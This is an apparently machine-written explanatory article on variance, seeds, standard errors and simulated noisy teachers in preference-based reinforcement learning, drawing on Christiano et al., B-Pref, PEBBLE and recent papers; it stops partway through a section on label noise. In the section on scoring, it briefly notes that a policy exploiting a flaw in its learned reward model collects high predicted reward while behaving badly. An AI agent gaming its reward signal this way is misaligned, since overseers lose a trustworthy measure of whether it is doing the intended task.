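# Variance and standard errors in preference-based reinforcement learning experiments

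## How a preference-based experiment works and what one run measures

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the reward function first, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. It is much easier to judge which of two scrambled eggs is better. A preference-based method collects such judgements, infers a reward function from them, and trains the agent on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann,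 Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The newer term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" at first meant the same thing but now usually covers other kinds of feedback as well as comparisons.

Two agents trained by the same method will get different scores. The differences can be large even when training doesn't use preferences. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, describe a case where ten trials of one reinforcement learning algorithm, with identical settings, split into two groups of five whose average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. Preference-based training adds a teacher and a second learned network, so more can vary between runs.

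### The training loop

The method of Christiano and colleagues uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes an observation and an action and outputs a predicted reward. Three processes run at the same time and pass their outputs to one another.

The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The agent never receives the task's own reward.

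Meanwhile, the software cuts the recorded behaviour into segments, clips of one to two seconds, and sends pairs of them, called queries, to a teacher. The teacher picks the better segment, declares a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the software drops the query from the data. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. To choose queries, the software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions differ most.

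The remaining process fits the reward model to all the labels so far, the label set. It needs a formula that connects rewards to choices, and the standard one comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ for the reward model. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is

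$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 over one segment and 2 over the other, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a gap in points into a probability of victory. The formula is still commonly used. For example, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) applies a version of it to teams, with a separate reward model for each agent.

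Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_i \Big( y_i \log \hat P_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat P_i) \Big),$$

where $\hat P_i$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment in query $i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher preferred that segment, 0 if the teacher preferred the other one, and ½ for a tie. In the example, a label that agrees with the prediction costs $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ and a label that contradicts it costs $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, so the network changes most in response to labels that it predicted badly. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which pulls the 73% down to about 71% and stops a single slip on an obvious pair from costing an enormous amount.

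The cycle then repeats as the policy improves under the new reward model and reaches situations that no earlier segment showed, which supply new queries. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels come from an untrained policy at the start, and the labelling rate then declines, reaching half its initial value after two million frames. Training suffers if labelling stops early. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys.

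A run is one complete trial of this procedure, from freshly initialised networks to a final evaluation. The run both uses the label set and shapes it, because the segments available for comparison depend on the policy's behaviour, which depends on earlier labels.

### Why the test tasks already have a reward

Researchers mostly test these methods on tasks that already have a reward function, because a known reward lets them do two things that would otherwise be hard.

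A simulated teacher can replace the human. It is a program that adds up the task's reward over each of the two segments and prefers the one with the larger total. Its answers are instant and free, however many runs there are. Human contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per query, or between 30 minutes and five hours for a single run. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, calls evaluation with real people prohibitive for this reason. Its simulated teachers can also make several kinds of errors.

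The task's own reward is also used to score the agent. The experimenter adds it up over an episode to get the true return, which is hidden from the agent. The reward model's predictions are unsuitable for scoring because a policy that has found a flaw in the reward model will collect a lot of predicted reward while behaving badly. Predicted totals also can't be compared between runs, since each run has its own reward model. When a task has no reward function, there may be no numerical score. For example, Christiano and colleagues presented videos instead of a score when they taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

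Recent work uses the same setup. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests a method for combining several teachers on four control tasks. It uses simulated teachers from B-Pref and includes a comparison agent trained directly on the true reward. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses vision-language models to label segments in some experiments but still scores the agents by their return on the task.

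Hiding the reward includes removing clues to it from the environment. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so Christiano and colleagues removed those endings and put a penalty in the hidden reward instead. They also blacked out the score display in the Atari games.

The true return measures success at the task as its designer coded it, which may not be exactly what the teacher wanted. On the four-legged Ant robot, contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The agent trained on their labels earned a higher true return than agents trained on a simulated teacher's labels, even though the simulated teacher always judged clips by the true reward. Apparently the preference for standing upright made the task easier to learn.

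### Episodes, runs and methods

A claim such as "method A scores 740" could refer to three different things, and the statistics differ for each.

An evaluation episode is one rollout of a trained policy. The true return varies between episodes because the starting position, the environment, or the policy's choices may be random. Averaging over many episodes gives a precise score for *this particular policy*.

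A run produces one trained policy, and so one score. Researchers start each run from a different seed, the number that fixes the program's pseudo-random choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls a result from a single seed an anecdote, lists initial weights, exploration and the order of the training data among the things that vary. It also lists small irregularities in graphics processors that a seed may not control.

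A method is the procedure that all the runs share, including its settings. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to a subspecies of laboratory rat, with each trained agent as one animal. Learning about the subspecies requires testing more than one rat, because sending the same rat through a maze a hundred times only teaches us about that rat. Colas and colleagues express the same idea mathematically by treating a method's performance as a random variable $X$, with each run yielding one draw from it.

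*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which deals with ordinary reinforcement learning, correctly distinguishes episodes from seeds. Each evaluation consists of 100 episodes, and a seed's score is the mean over its last 25 evaluations, or 2,500 episodes. Three seeds give 7,500 episodes per method, but the sample size is three, so the paper reports the mean and standard deviation of the three seed scores. Treating the episodes as independent evidence about the method would mean dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 7,500 (about 87) instead of the square root of 3 (about 1.7), which would produce an unjustifiably small error bar. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, and *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends stating the number of independent samples separately from the number of observations. More episodes per run make each run's score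 more precise but give almost no information about how a fourth run would have turned out.

### Five runs worked through

Suppose a researcher trains a method with five seeds and evaluates each final policy over enough episodes to estimate its score precisely. In this invented example, the true returns are 590, 730, 770, 790 and 820, so the mean is 3,700 / 5 = 740.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The distances are −150, −10, 30, 50 and 80, and their squares add up to 22,500 + 100 + 900 + 2,500 + 6,400 = 32,400. Dividing by 4 gives 8,100. The divisor is $n-1$ rather than $n$ because the distances start from the sample's own mean, so any four of them determine the fifth. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance:

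$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2} = \sqrt{8100} = 90.$$

It is in the same units as the returns and describes how far a single run tends to land from the average run.

The standard error concerns the 740 itself. Another five seeds would have given another mean, perhaps 700 or 765, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that mean over imagined repetitions of the whole experiment. For independent runs the estimate is

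$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt n} = \frac{90}{\sqrt 5} \approx 40.$$

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 95% interval is $\bar x \pm t \cdot SE$, where $t$ depends on the number of runs and equals 2.776 for five. That gives 740 ± 112, or 628 to 852. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses a multiplier of 1.96, which would give 661 to 819 here. That range is too narrow for so few runs, because 1.96 is right only when the standard deviation is known exactly, and the value of 90 is estimated from only five scores.

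The 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the method's true mean. It doesn't mean that 95% of runs fall inside the interval. In the example, one of the five runs, the 590, lies outside it.

Now suppose the researcher adds runs and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the standard deviation stays at 90.

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
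|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 52 | mean ± 224 |
| 5 | 90 | 40 | mean ± 112 |
| 10 | 90 | 28 | mean ± 64 |
| 20 | 90 | 20 | mean ± 42 |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | mean ± 18 |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error but has no systematic effect on the standard deviation. As Patterson and colleagues point out, the standard deviation settles towards its true value as runs accumulate instead of shrinking to zero. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, writes that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data and the standard error reflects the precision of the mean. Christiano and colleagues note that training on learned rewards tends to be less stable and have higher variance than training on the true reward, with a comparable mean. They are describing the spread between runs, which more runs would estimate more precisely but not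 reduce.

The formulas also work only if the sample covers the typical range of outcomes. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, many times on a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs ended very badly. A sample of ten runs has roughly a 60% chance of including no such failures. A researcher with no failures in the sample would overestimate the mean and underestimate both the standard deviation and the standard error.

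### What a repetition would repeat

The standard error is defined in terms of imagined repetitions of the experiment, and in preference-based reinforcement learning it isn't obvious what counts as a repetition. The five scores above could have come from five runs of the full loop with a simulated teacher. Each run then produced its own segments, queries and labels, and the 90 includes all of that variation. Or the researcher could have paid people to label one fixed collection of segments and trained five times on the result. Fixed collections are common in the preference training of language models, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. In that case every run uses the same labels, so chance errors in them can push all five scores in the same direction. The scores can then agree closely and still be wrong, and dividing by $\sqrt 5$ doesn't account for this shared error.

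Both researchers would report 740 ± 40. To interpret that figure, a reader has to know what someone repeating the experiment would draw again and what they would keep the same.

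## Variation from random initialisation, query selection and rollouts

Even with a teacher who never makes a mistake, two runs of the same method will usually end with different policies, because a run contains many random choices that have nothing to do with label errors. They are easiest to see in a specific algorithm. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, give step-by-step pseudocode for a preference-based method that many later experiments use as a starting point. With a few details from other work, the choices come in roughly this order:

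1. The reward model starts from random weights, so it assigns different rewards to different situations before it has seen any labels.
2. The policy also starts from random weights, so untrained agents already behave differently.
3. The agent explores by drawing its actions from a probability distribution. PEBBLE begins with 10,000 steps without a teacher, in which the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. These steps supply the first segments.
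4. The program draws candidate pairs of segments at random and selects some of them as queries.
5. Both networks learn from minibatches, small random samples of the stored data. Christiano and colleagues also train each member of the reward-model ensemble on its own random resample of the label set.
6. The environment may have random starting positions or random dynamics.
7. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.
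8. The final evaluation episodes have their own random starting positions and sometimes random actions.

Most of these sources of variation affect any reinforcement learning experiment. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) lists initialisation, exploration noise, random dynamics and variations in parameters as the usual sources, and describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice. Preference-based training adds variation from the reward model's initial weights, its minibatches and the choice of queries.

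### What a seed controls

A seed controls the initial weights, sampled actions, candidate queries and minibatches if the program draws all of them from seeded random number generators. The simulator often has a separate generator. Patterson and colleagues distinguish the agent's seed, which controls initialisation and decisions, from the environment's seed, which controls simulated noise and starting states.

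With careful engineering, fixing the seed can make training exactly reproducible. *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on the robot simulator Gazebo, was tested for this on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed, each in its own process, all produced identical network parameters and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had a mean final return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean.

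In many setups, fixing the seed does not make a run exactly reproducible. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) warns that reruns with identical configurations can diverge substantially on its FormulaOne tasks, and that seeds cannot reproduce the starting states in its Bullet simulator. Even a rounding difference in the last decimal place can cause runs to diverge, because it may eventually change a sampled action, after which the two agents learn from different data.

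Fixing the random seed does not control a human teacher's behaviour or the timing of a run. In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, labelling and training run in parallel, so the number of policy updates between two labels depends on how fast the person labels and the machine trains. They attribute the irregular progress of one simulated robot, Hopper, to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

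Perfect reproducibility also doesn't make a method's average performance any more certain. The five identical GzDRL runs count as one sample, so their standard deviation of zero doesn't measure how results would vary across seeds.

The source of the variance is also harder to identify when parts of the program share a seed. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) introduces SARA, a method that learns rewards from a fixed collection of labelled segments, and uses the same seed for the reward-learning network and the policy. The two main methods it compares against do the same. Eight seeds then give eight combinations of a learned reward and a policy, and readers cannot tell from the scores whether the spread comes from reward learning or policy training. Separating the two would require training several policies on each of several learned rewards.

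### Why a learned reward adds variation

Christiano and colleagues remarked that training on learned rewards was less stable and had higher variance. They were describing learning curves for simulated robots, averaged over five runs, and gave no estimate of the variance. But there is good reason to expect the effect, because a few hundred labels are compatible with many different reward functions.

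Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total over a segment of $k$ steps by $kc$. If both segments in a query have the same length, the difference between their totals stays the same, and so does the predicted preference. Christiano and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by rescaling the learned rewards to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation.

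Rescaling doesn't help with situations that no labelled segment contains. For example, an early policy in a corridor with five cells might only reach the first three. The teacher prefers segments further to the right. One reward model assigns the cells rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another assigns 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. They agree on the first three cells, so they have the same loss on every label. But an agent trained on the first model will walk to the end of the corridor, while an agent trained on the second will stop in the middle. The rewards in the last two cells depend on how the network extrapolates, which depends partly on its initial weights.

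Preference labels also constrain only the total reward over a segment, so two reward models can divide the same total differently among the steps. This can change how quickly an agent learns, even when the best policy is the same.

Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, connect this ambiguity to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward from demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. This only partly carries over to preferences, because a zero reward gives each segment in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Its loss is therefore $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per label, which is higher than the loss of a reward model that gets the preferences right. Their more general argument, that fewer queries leave more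 reward functions possible, does apply to preferences.

SARA's results show fairly directly how much the learned reward depends on the seed. Its label sets contain 100 to 500 pairs of segments that people had already compared, so all eight seeds learned from the same labels. The paper correlates each learned reward with the task's own reward. On one simulated kitchen task, the correlation averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.36 across seeds, so some seeds must have learned a reward with little relation to the true one. On a walking task, the mean was 0.73 and the standard deviation was 0.02. The seed's effect therefore depends on the task, and it also depends on the method. Preference Transformer, an earlier method that fits a reward model to the labels in the standard way, had a lower but steadier correlation on the kitchen task, with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

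More variation in the reward doesn't always mean more variation in the return. In the same experiments, agents trained on the true reward had scores with a larger standard deviation on five of the six main tasks than Preference Transformer agents trained on labels with no added errors. On one hopping task, the true reward gave 80.8 ± 44.5 and Preference Transformer gave 89.6 ± 28.3. These standard deviations include variation between evaluation episodes, so they don't isolate the variation between trained policies, but the results are still a reason not to treat the remark from 2017 as a general rule. The SARA experiments use a fixed dataset, so an unlucky early reward model can't affect which behaviour the teacher sees later. This may explain part of the disagreement with the 2017 remark.

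### An experiment on the initial rewards

Verma and Kambhampati studied the reward model's initial weights in two gridworlds, of 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves up, down, left or right. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and the true reward is the negative of the agent's straight-line distance to it. A simulated teacher supplies the labels.

A gridworld is small enough to print the initial reward for every cell. Standard initialisation methods draw the weights uniformly from some range, but the resulting rewards were patchy, with high peaks in some places. On the smaller grid, three seeds of one common method put the high rewards in quite different places. The agent performed much better when the peak happened to lie towards the goal than when the initial rewards led it elsewhere. In principle, training should correct a bad start, but in these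 experiments it often didn't correct it enough.

Their fix adds one step before the first query. The agent explores for 15 episodes without a teacher, and the program then trains the reward model to output the same constant for every state that the agent visited. With $s_i$ for those states and $\hat r$ for the reward model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \sum_i \lVert \hat r(s_i) - \epsilon \rVert_2 .$$

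They set $\epsilon$ to 0.4 for the rewards they display. After this step almost every cell of the small grid had a predicted reward of about 0.4. On the larger grid the rewards were less even, particularly far from the start, but still more consistent than before. Training then continues with the PEBBLE procedure. The extra step needs no labels and little computation.

On the small grid, Verma and Kambhampati compared their method with four other initialisations: two standard random ones, all weights equal to one, and all weights equal to zero. Their method had a higher return than the others and varied less between runs than all of them except the zero weights, which performed poorly. Zero weights also produce perfectly even initial rewards, so even rewards are evidently not sufficient for good performance. A network with all its weights at zero has trouble learning because its units receive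 identical updates, and its results varied little because it failed consistently. On the larger grid, the new method also beat a standard random initialisation.

The main weakness is that the comparison on the small grid averages only three runs per method, which is very few for estimating a mean and even worse for estimating a spread. If returns are roughly normal, two methods with the same true standard deviation will show sample standard deviations that differ by a factor of three or more in one in five comparisons. The maps of initial rewards are convincing evidence that seeds produce different starting points. The claim that evening out these starting points makes final performance more stable is plausible, but it needs many more runs and tests on tasks larger than a gridworld.

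*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to avoid a random starting reward, which is to begin with a rough prior reward and learn a correction to it from preferences. In its tests on simulated robot arms, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when each update of the reward model came with only 5 new labels instead of 50, or when feedback came every 20,000 steps instead of every 5,000. The method with a prior was generally more resilient, although one version of it also struggled with small batches of labels. These average success rates support the idea that a randomly initialised reward model needs many labels, but they don't measure the variation between seeds.

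### How a seed changes the labels

In online training, the program collects labels as the agent learns, so the initial reward also affects which labels it collects. For example, two gridworld runs with the same error-free teacher can have different label sets after fifty queries. In the first run, the initial reward happens to be high near the goal, so the agent goes there and the teacher compares segments from that area. In the second, the initial reward is high along the left edge, so the agent spends its time there and the teacher compares segments that all lie far from the goal.

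This feedback between labels and behaviour can correct an early error, because when the agent goes to the wrong place, the teacher can say so. It can also preserve the error if the agent stops visiting the places where it would have learned better. Verma and Kambhampati observe that many early queries show two nearly identical trajectories, which wastes labels and tires a human teacher. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the first labels for 200 passes before starting to train the policy. They said they did this to reduce the chance of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model.

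The rule for choosing queries also makes the labels depend on the seed. Selection by ensemble disagreement depends partly on the networks' random initial weights and resampled data. PEBBLE's usual rule instead favours pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50. Lee and colleagues found that both rules beat random selection on a four-legged robot but gave no benefit over it on two simpler robots. In Christiano and colleagues' tests, selection by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. It isn't clear whether these rules increase or reduce variation between runs, because they make the queries depend more on the particular reward model but also direct labels to where that model is uncertain.

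PEBBLE reduces one lasting effect of a bad start. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all of the agent's stored experience, so the agent no longer learns from outdated rewards. In the PEBBLE experiments, this relabelling greatly improved performance on the four-legged robot, but it can't supply experience that the agent never had.

Label and seed effects therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. A wrong label about the left edge might ruin a run whose agent already tends to go there but make no difference to a run whose agent no longer does. With a fixed label set, a researcher can train many seeds on the same labels, then repeat with another set. In online training, a new seed leads to new queries, so the labels change too. Replaying one run's labels in another would keep them fixed, but this would be a different method because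 the labels would no longer respond to the agent's behaviour.

The teacher's errors can also depend on the seed. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a simulated teacher that gives wrong answers on the pairs whose predicted total rewards are closest under the reward model. Each run has its own reward model, so the errors fall on different pairs.

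### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

In the earlier example, five runs had a mean of 740 and a standard error of about 40. If the return of each policy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, averaging 25 episodes leaves an error of about 20 in each score, and averaging 10,000 leaves an error of about 1. The extra episodes don't change the policies, so their scores would still lie between roughly 590 and 820, and the standard error of the method's mean would still be about 40.

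*RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to design ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. On the MountainCar task, each run of one of these algorithms either succeeded, with a return of about −130, or failed, with a return of exactly −200. The first evaluation used three seeds, two of which failed, and gave a mean of −178.6. With ten seeds, eight succeeded and the mean was −144.9. Running more episodes with the first three policies would only have made the estimate of their own mean more precise. If one run in five fails, about one in ten samples of three runs will contain at least two failures.

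Researchers still need to run enough episodes to tell the policies apart. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tests whether seeds differ by more than the measurement error in policies that learn to control a real robot arm by imitation. With four different seeds, a type of policy called SmolVLA succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10 episodes. Much of that difference came from whether the arm moved at all. It failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 episodes, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if all four seeds had the same failure rate (p = 0.001). Among the episodes in which the arm started, the success rates were statistically indistinguishable. For another type, ACT, the seeds differed no more than repeated tests of a single policy might.

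Scores sometimes vary more between episodes than between seeds. In SARA's tests on a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, individual episodes within a single evaluation ranged from slightly below zero to 179 on a normalised scale. The paper attributes the large error bars on these tasks to variation within seeds, presumably from random starting positions, rather than between them. Running more episodes would help there by making each run's score more precise.

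### Recent measurements of the spread

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* has some of the most extensive recent figures for preference-based control. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final return over five seeds for PEBBLE and two related methods, RUNE and SURF. RUNE uses uncertainty in the reward model to guide exploration, and SURF extends the label set with artificial labels and altered segments. In all these experiments, the simulated teacher answered a random 10% of queries incorrectly.

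| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 864 ± 87 | 869 ± 90 | 716 ± 64 |
| HalfCheetah | 635 ± 55 | 655 ± 64 | 396 ± 101 |
| Quadruped | 268 ± 93 | 247 ± 59 | 201 ± 50 |
| Hammer | 2,478 ± 462 | 2,179 ± 572 | 2,080 ± 665 |
| Button Press | 2,216 ± 1,061 | 2,569 ± 796 | 2,790 ± 511 |
| Sweep Into | 850 ± 934 | 667 ± 564 | 1,432 ± 1,452 |

The spread varies much more between tasks than between methods. On Walker, the standard deviation is about a tenth of the mean for all three methods. On Sweep Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, it is 85% to 110% of the mean. Probably one or two of the five runs made good progress and the others made very little, in which case the mean of 850 doesn't describe a typical run. Patterson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained 1,000 agents with DQN on a version of MountainCar. The average return was about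 −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group scored around −250.

With spreads this large, five seeds can leave the mean very uncertain. *CRAX* (2026), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark that does not use preferences, measured how the 95% confidence interval narrows with more seeds, using 20 seeds in each of eight environments. Averaged over tasks, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The drop from three to five seeds is close to what the interval formula gives for a constant standard deviation, so it mostly reflects the formula's dependence on the number of seeds. With ten seeds, the half-width ranged from 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest.

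Each run in the preference table had different initial weights, different queries and different wrong labels. All three contribute to the standard deviations, which therefore can't be attributed to seeds alone. The results don't include a condition with an error-free teacher, which would have removed the variation from wrong labels.

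## Noise in the preference labels

A preference label can contradict a task's reward for several reasons, and only some of them are mistakes. Suppose a person compares two clips of a walking robot in a task that rewards forward speed.

If both robots move at nearly the same speed, the person may have to guess, and might answer differently if asked again. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this, because its predicted preference approaches 50% as the gap in reward shrinks. These guesses can be informative. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018) points out that a teacher who always picks the better clip gives the same label whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. If the teacher sometimes picks the worse clip when the rewards are close, many labels together show which pairs are close.

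The person may also see the difference perfectly well and press the wrong key. This can happen on any pair, however easy.

Labellers also disagree with each other. One may care most about speed and another about a steady gait, and each may be consistent. If 60% of labellers prefer the faster robot and a different person answers each query, the labels look like those of one person who picks the faster robot 60% of the time. The choice of labellers is then another source of variation between runs.

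Sometimes the labellers agree with each other but not with the benchmark's reward. For example, they might all penalise stumbling when the reward ignores it. The contractors' consistent preference for an upright Ant robot was a similar case. More labels from the same people wouldn't remove the discrepancy, because it isn't random.

### The B-Pref teachers

To study label noise without paying people, researchers have to write it down as a rule. The simulated teachers that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref are all versions of one program, which handles a query in four steps:

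1. If the total reward of both segments is below a skip threshold, the teacher discards the query.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an equality threshold, the teacher declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, the teacher draws a preference at random from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher reverses the answer.

This version replaces each segment's predicted total with

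$$\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r$ is the task's true reward for a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, and $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At zero the choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher stops making errors. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps more weight.

Lee and colleagues start from an error-free teacher, the Oracle, and change one setting at a time.

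| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, thresholds 0 | Always prefers the larger total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often picks the worse segment if the totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards queries in which neither segment is good |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
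| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the segment |

Rewards have different scales on different tasks, so the thresholds depend on how much the agent earns. Each threshold is 10% of the current policy's average reward over a segment. If an agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it earns an average of 30 per 50-step segment, and the threshold is 3. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a pair in which one segment was preferred early in training might count as a tie later.

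The stochastic teacher has no such adjustment, and its error rate depends on the units of the reward. It picks the worse of two segments 27% of the time when their total rewards differ by 1, but only about once in 22,000 queries when they differ by 10, so multiplying a task's reward by ten would make the same teacher almost perfect.

The myopic teacher always gives the same answer for the same pair, so its labels contain no randomness. It puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment, which means it consistently judges segments by a different objective from the benchmark's. None of the B-Pref teachers represents a group of people who disagree.

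Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method ten times with each teacher. Both methods often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. But on the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers led to better results than the Oracle. A likely reason is that the Oracle has to prefer one segment however small the difference, which trains the reward model to separate segments that are practically equal.

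*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the same teachers. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE's mean return over five runs was 620 with the Oracle (standard deviation 194), 743 with the Equal teacher (107) and 776 with the Skip teacher (66). MRN, another method in the comparison, did slightly better with the Oracle, so ties and skipped queries don't always help.

Their results also suggest that a teacher can increase the spread between runs without making random errors. On the Walker task, PEBBLE scored 877 ± 44 with the Oracle and 763 ± 166 with the myopic teacher. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and on the four-legged robot the myopic teacher made no difference. Still, a large spread alone is not evidence of random errors in the labels.

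### What random flips do to the labels

The mistake teacher is simple enough to analyse exactly. Let $p$ be the probability that a teacher prefers the first segment before any accident, and let $e$ be the probability that an accident reverses the answer. The recorded label can favour the first segment in two ways. Either the teacher preferred it and no accident happened, which has probability $p(1-e)$, or the teacher preferred the other segment and an accident reversed the answer, which has probability $(1-p)e$. Adding these gives

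$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

For $e = 0.1$ this is $0.8p + 0.1$. A preference of 100% becomes 90%, 73% becomes 68%, and 50% stays at 50%. Random flips move every other preference towards 50%. As long as $e$ is below one half, the better segment wins more often than it loses, so enough labels would recover the correct order. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they favour the worse segment.

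Papers describe noise in different ways, which can be confusing. Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. In the formula, this corresponds to $e = 0.05$, because a random answer is wrong half the time. B-Pref's mistake teacher has twice that error rate. Ibarz and colleagues accordingly replace the predicted probability $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$ in the loss function.

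Without such a correction, flips shrink the learned reward gaps, and large gaps shrink much more than small ones. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a preference probability $p$ into a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With 10% flips, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.78 and a true gap of 5 appears as 2.1. The reward model therefore tends to understate how much better the best behaviour is.

The correction counteracts this shrinkage. If 90% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the first segment, the corrected loss is lowest at $\hat P \approx 0.94$. Lee and colleagues tested what they describe as the same remedy, but they changed the labels instead of the prediction, replacing 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. This moves the best-fitting $\hat P$ in the wrong direction, down to 0.86, which may explain why they saw only marginal gains with the mistake teacher on Walker.

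Flips also limit how often two people can agree. On a clear-cut pair, two independent labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

If two labellers each err independently with probability $e$ on clear-cut pairs, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. When each is right 90% of the time, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so they agree on only 82% of these pairs. Observed agreement alone doesn't determine the error rate, because agreement also falls when pairs are close. If the underlying preference for one option is 73%, the same two labellers agree only about 57% of the time, even though their error rate is unchanged. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels match the benchmark's aim, since labellers who share a different aim could agree on every pair.

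For clear-cut pairs in which either segment is equally likely to be the better one, a label that is wrong with probability $e$ provides at most $1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits of information about which segment is better.

| Flip probability | Agreement between two labellers | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 0.71 bits |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.53 bits |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.28 bits |
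| 0.3 | 58% | 0.12 bits |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.03 bits |

By this measure, 1,000 labels are worth at most about 530 correct ones if 10% are flipped, and at most about 120 if 30% are flipped.

### The harm that all runs share

Suppose that each run of an experiment uses 1,000 labels and that each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The number of flips then averages 100, with a standard deviation of

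$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = \sqrt{90} \approx 9.5.$$

About 95% of runs will have between 81 and 119 wrong labels, so the amount of noise is nearly the same in every run.

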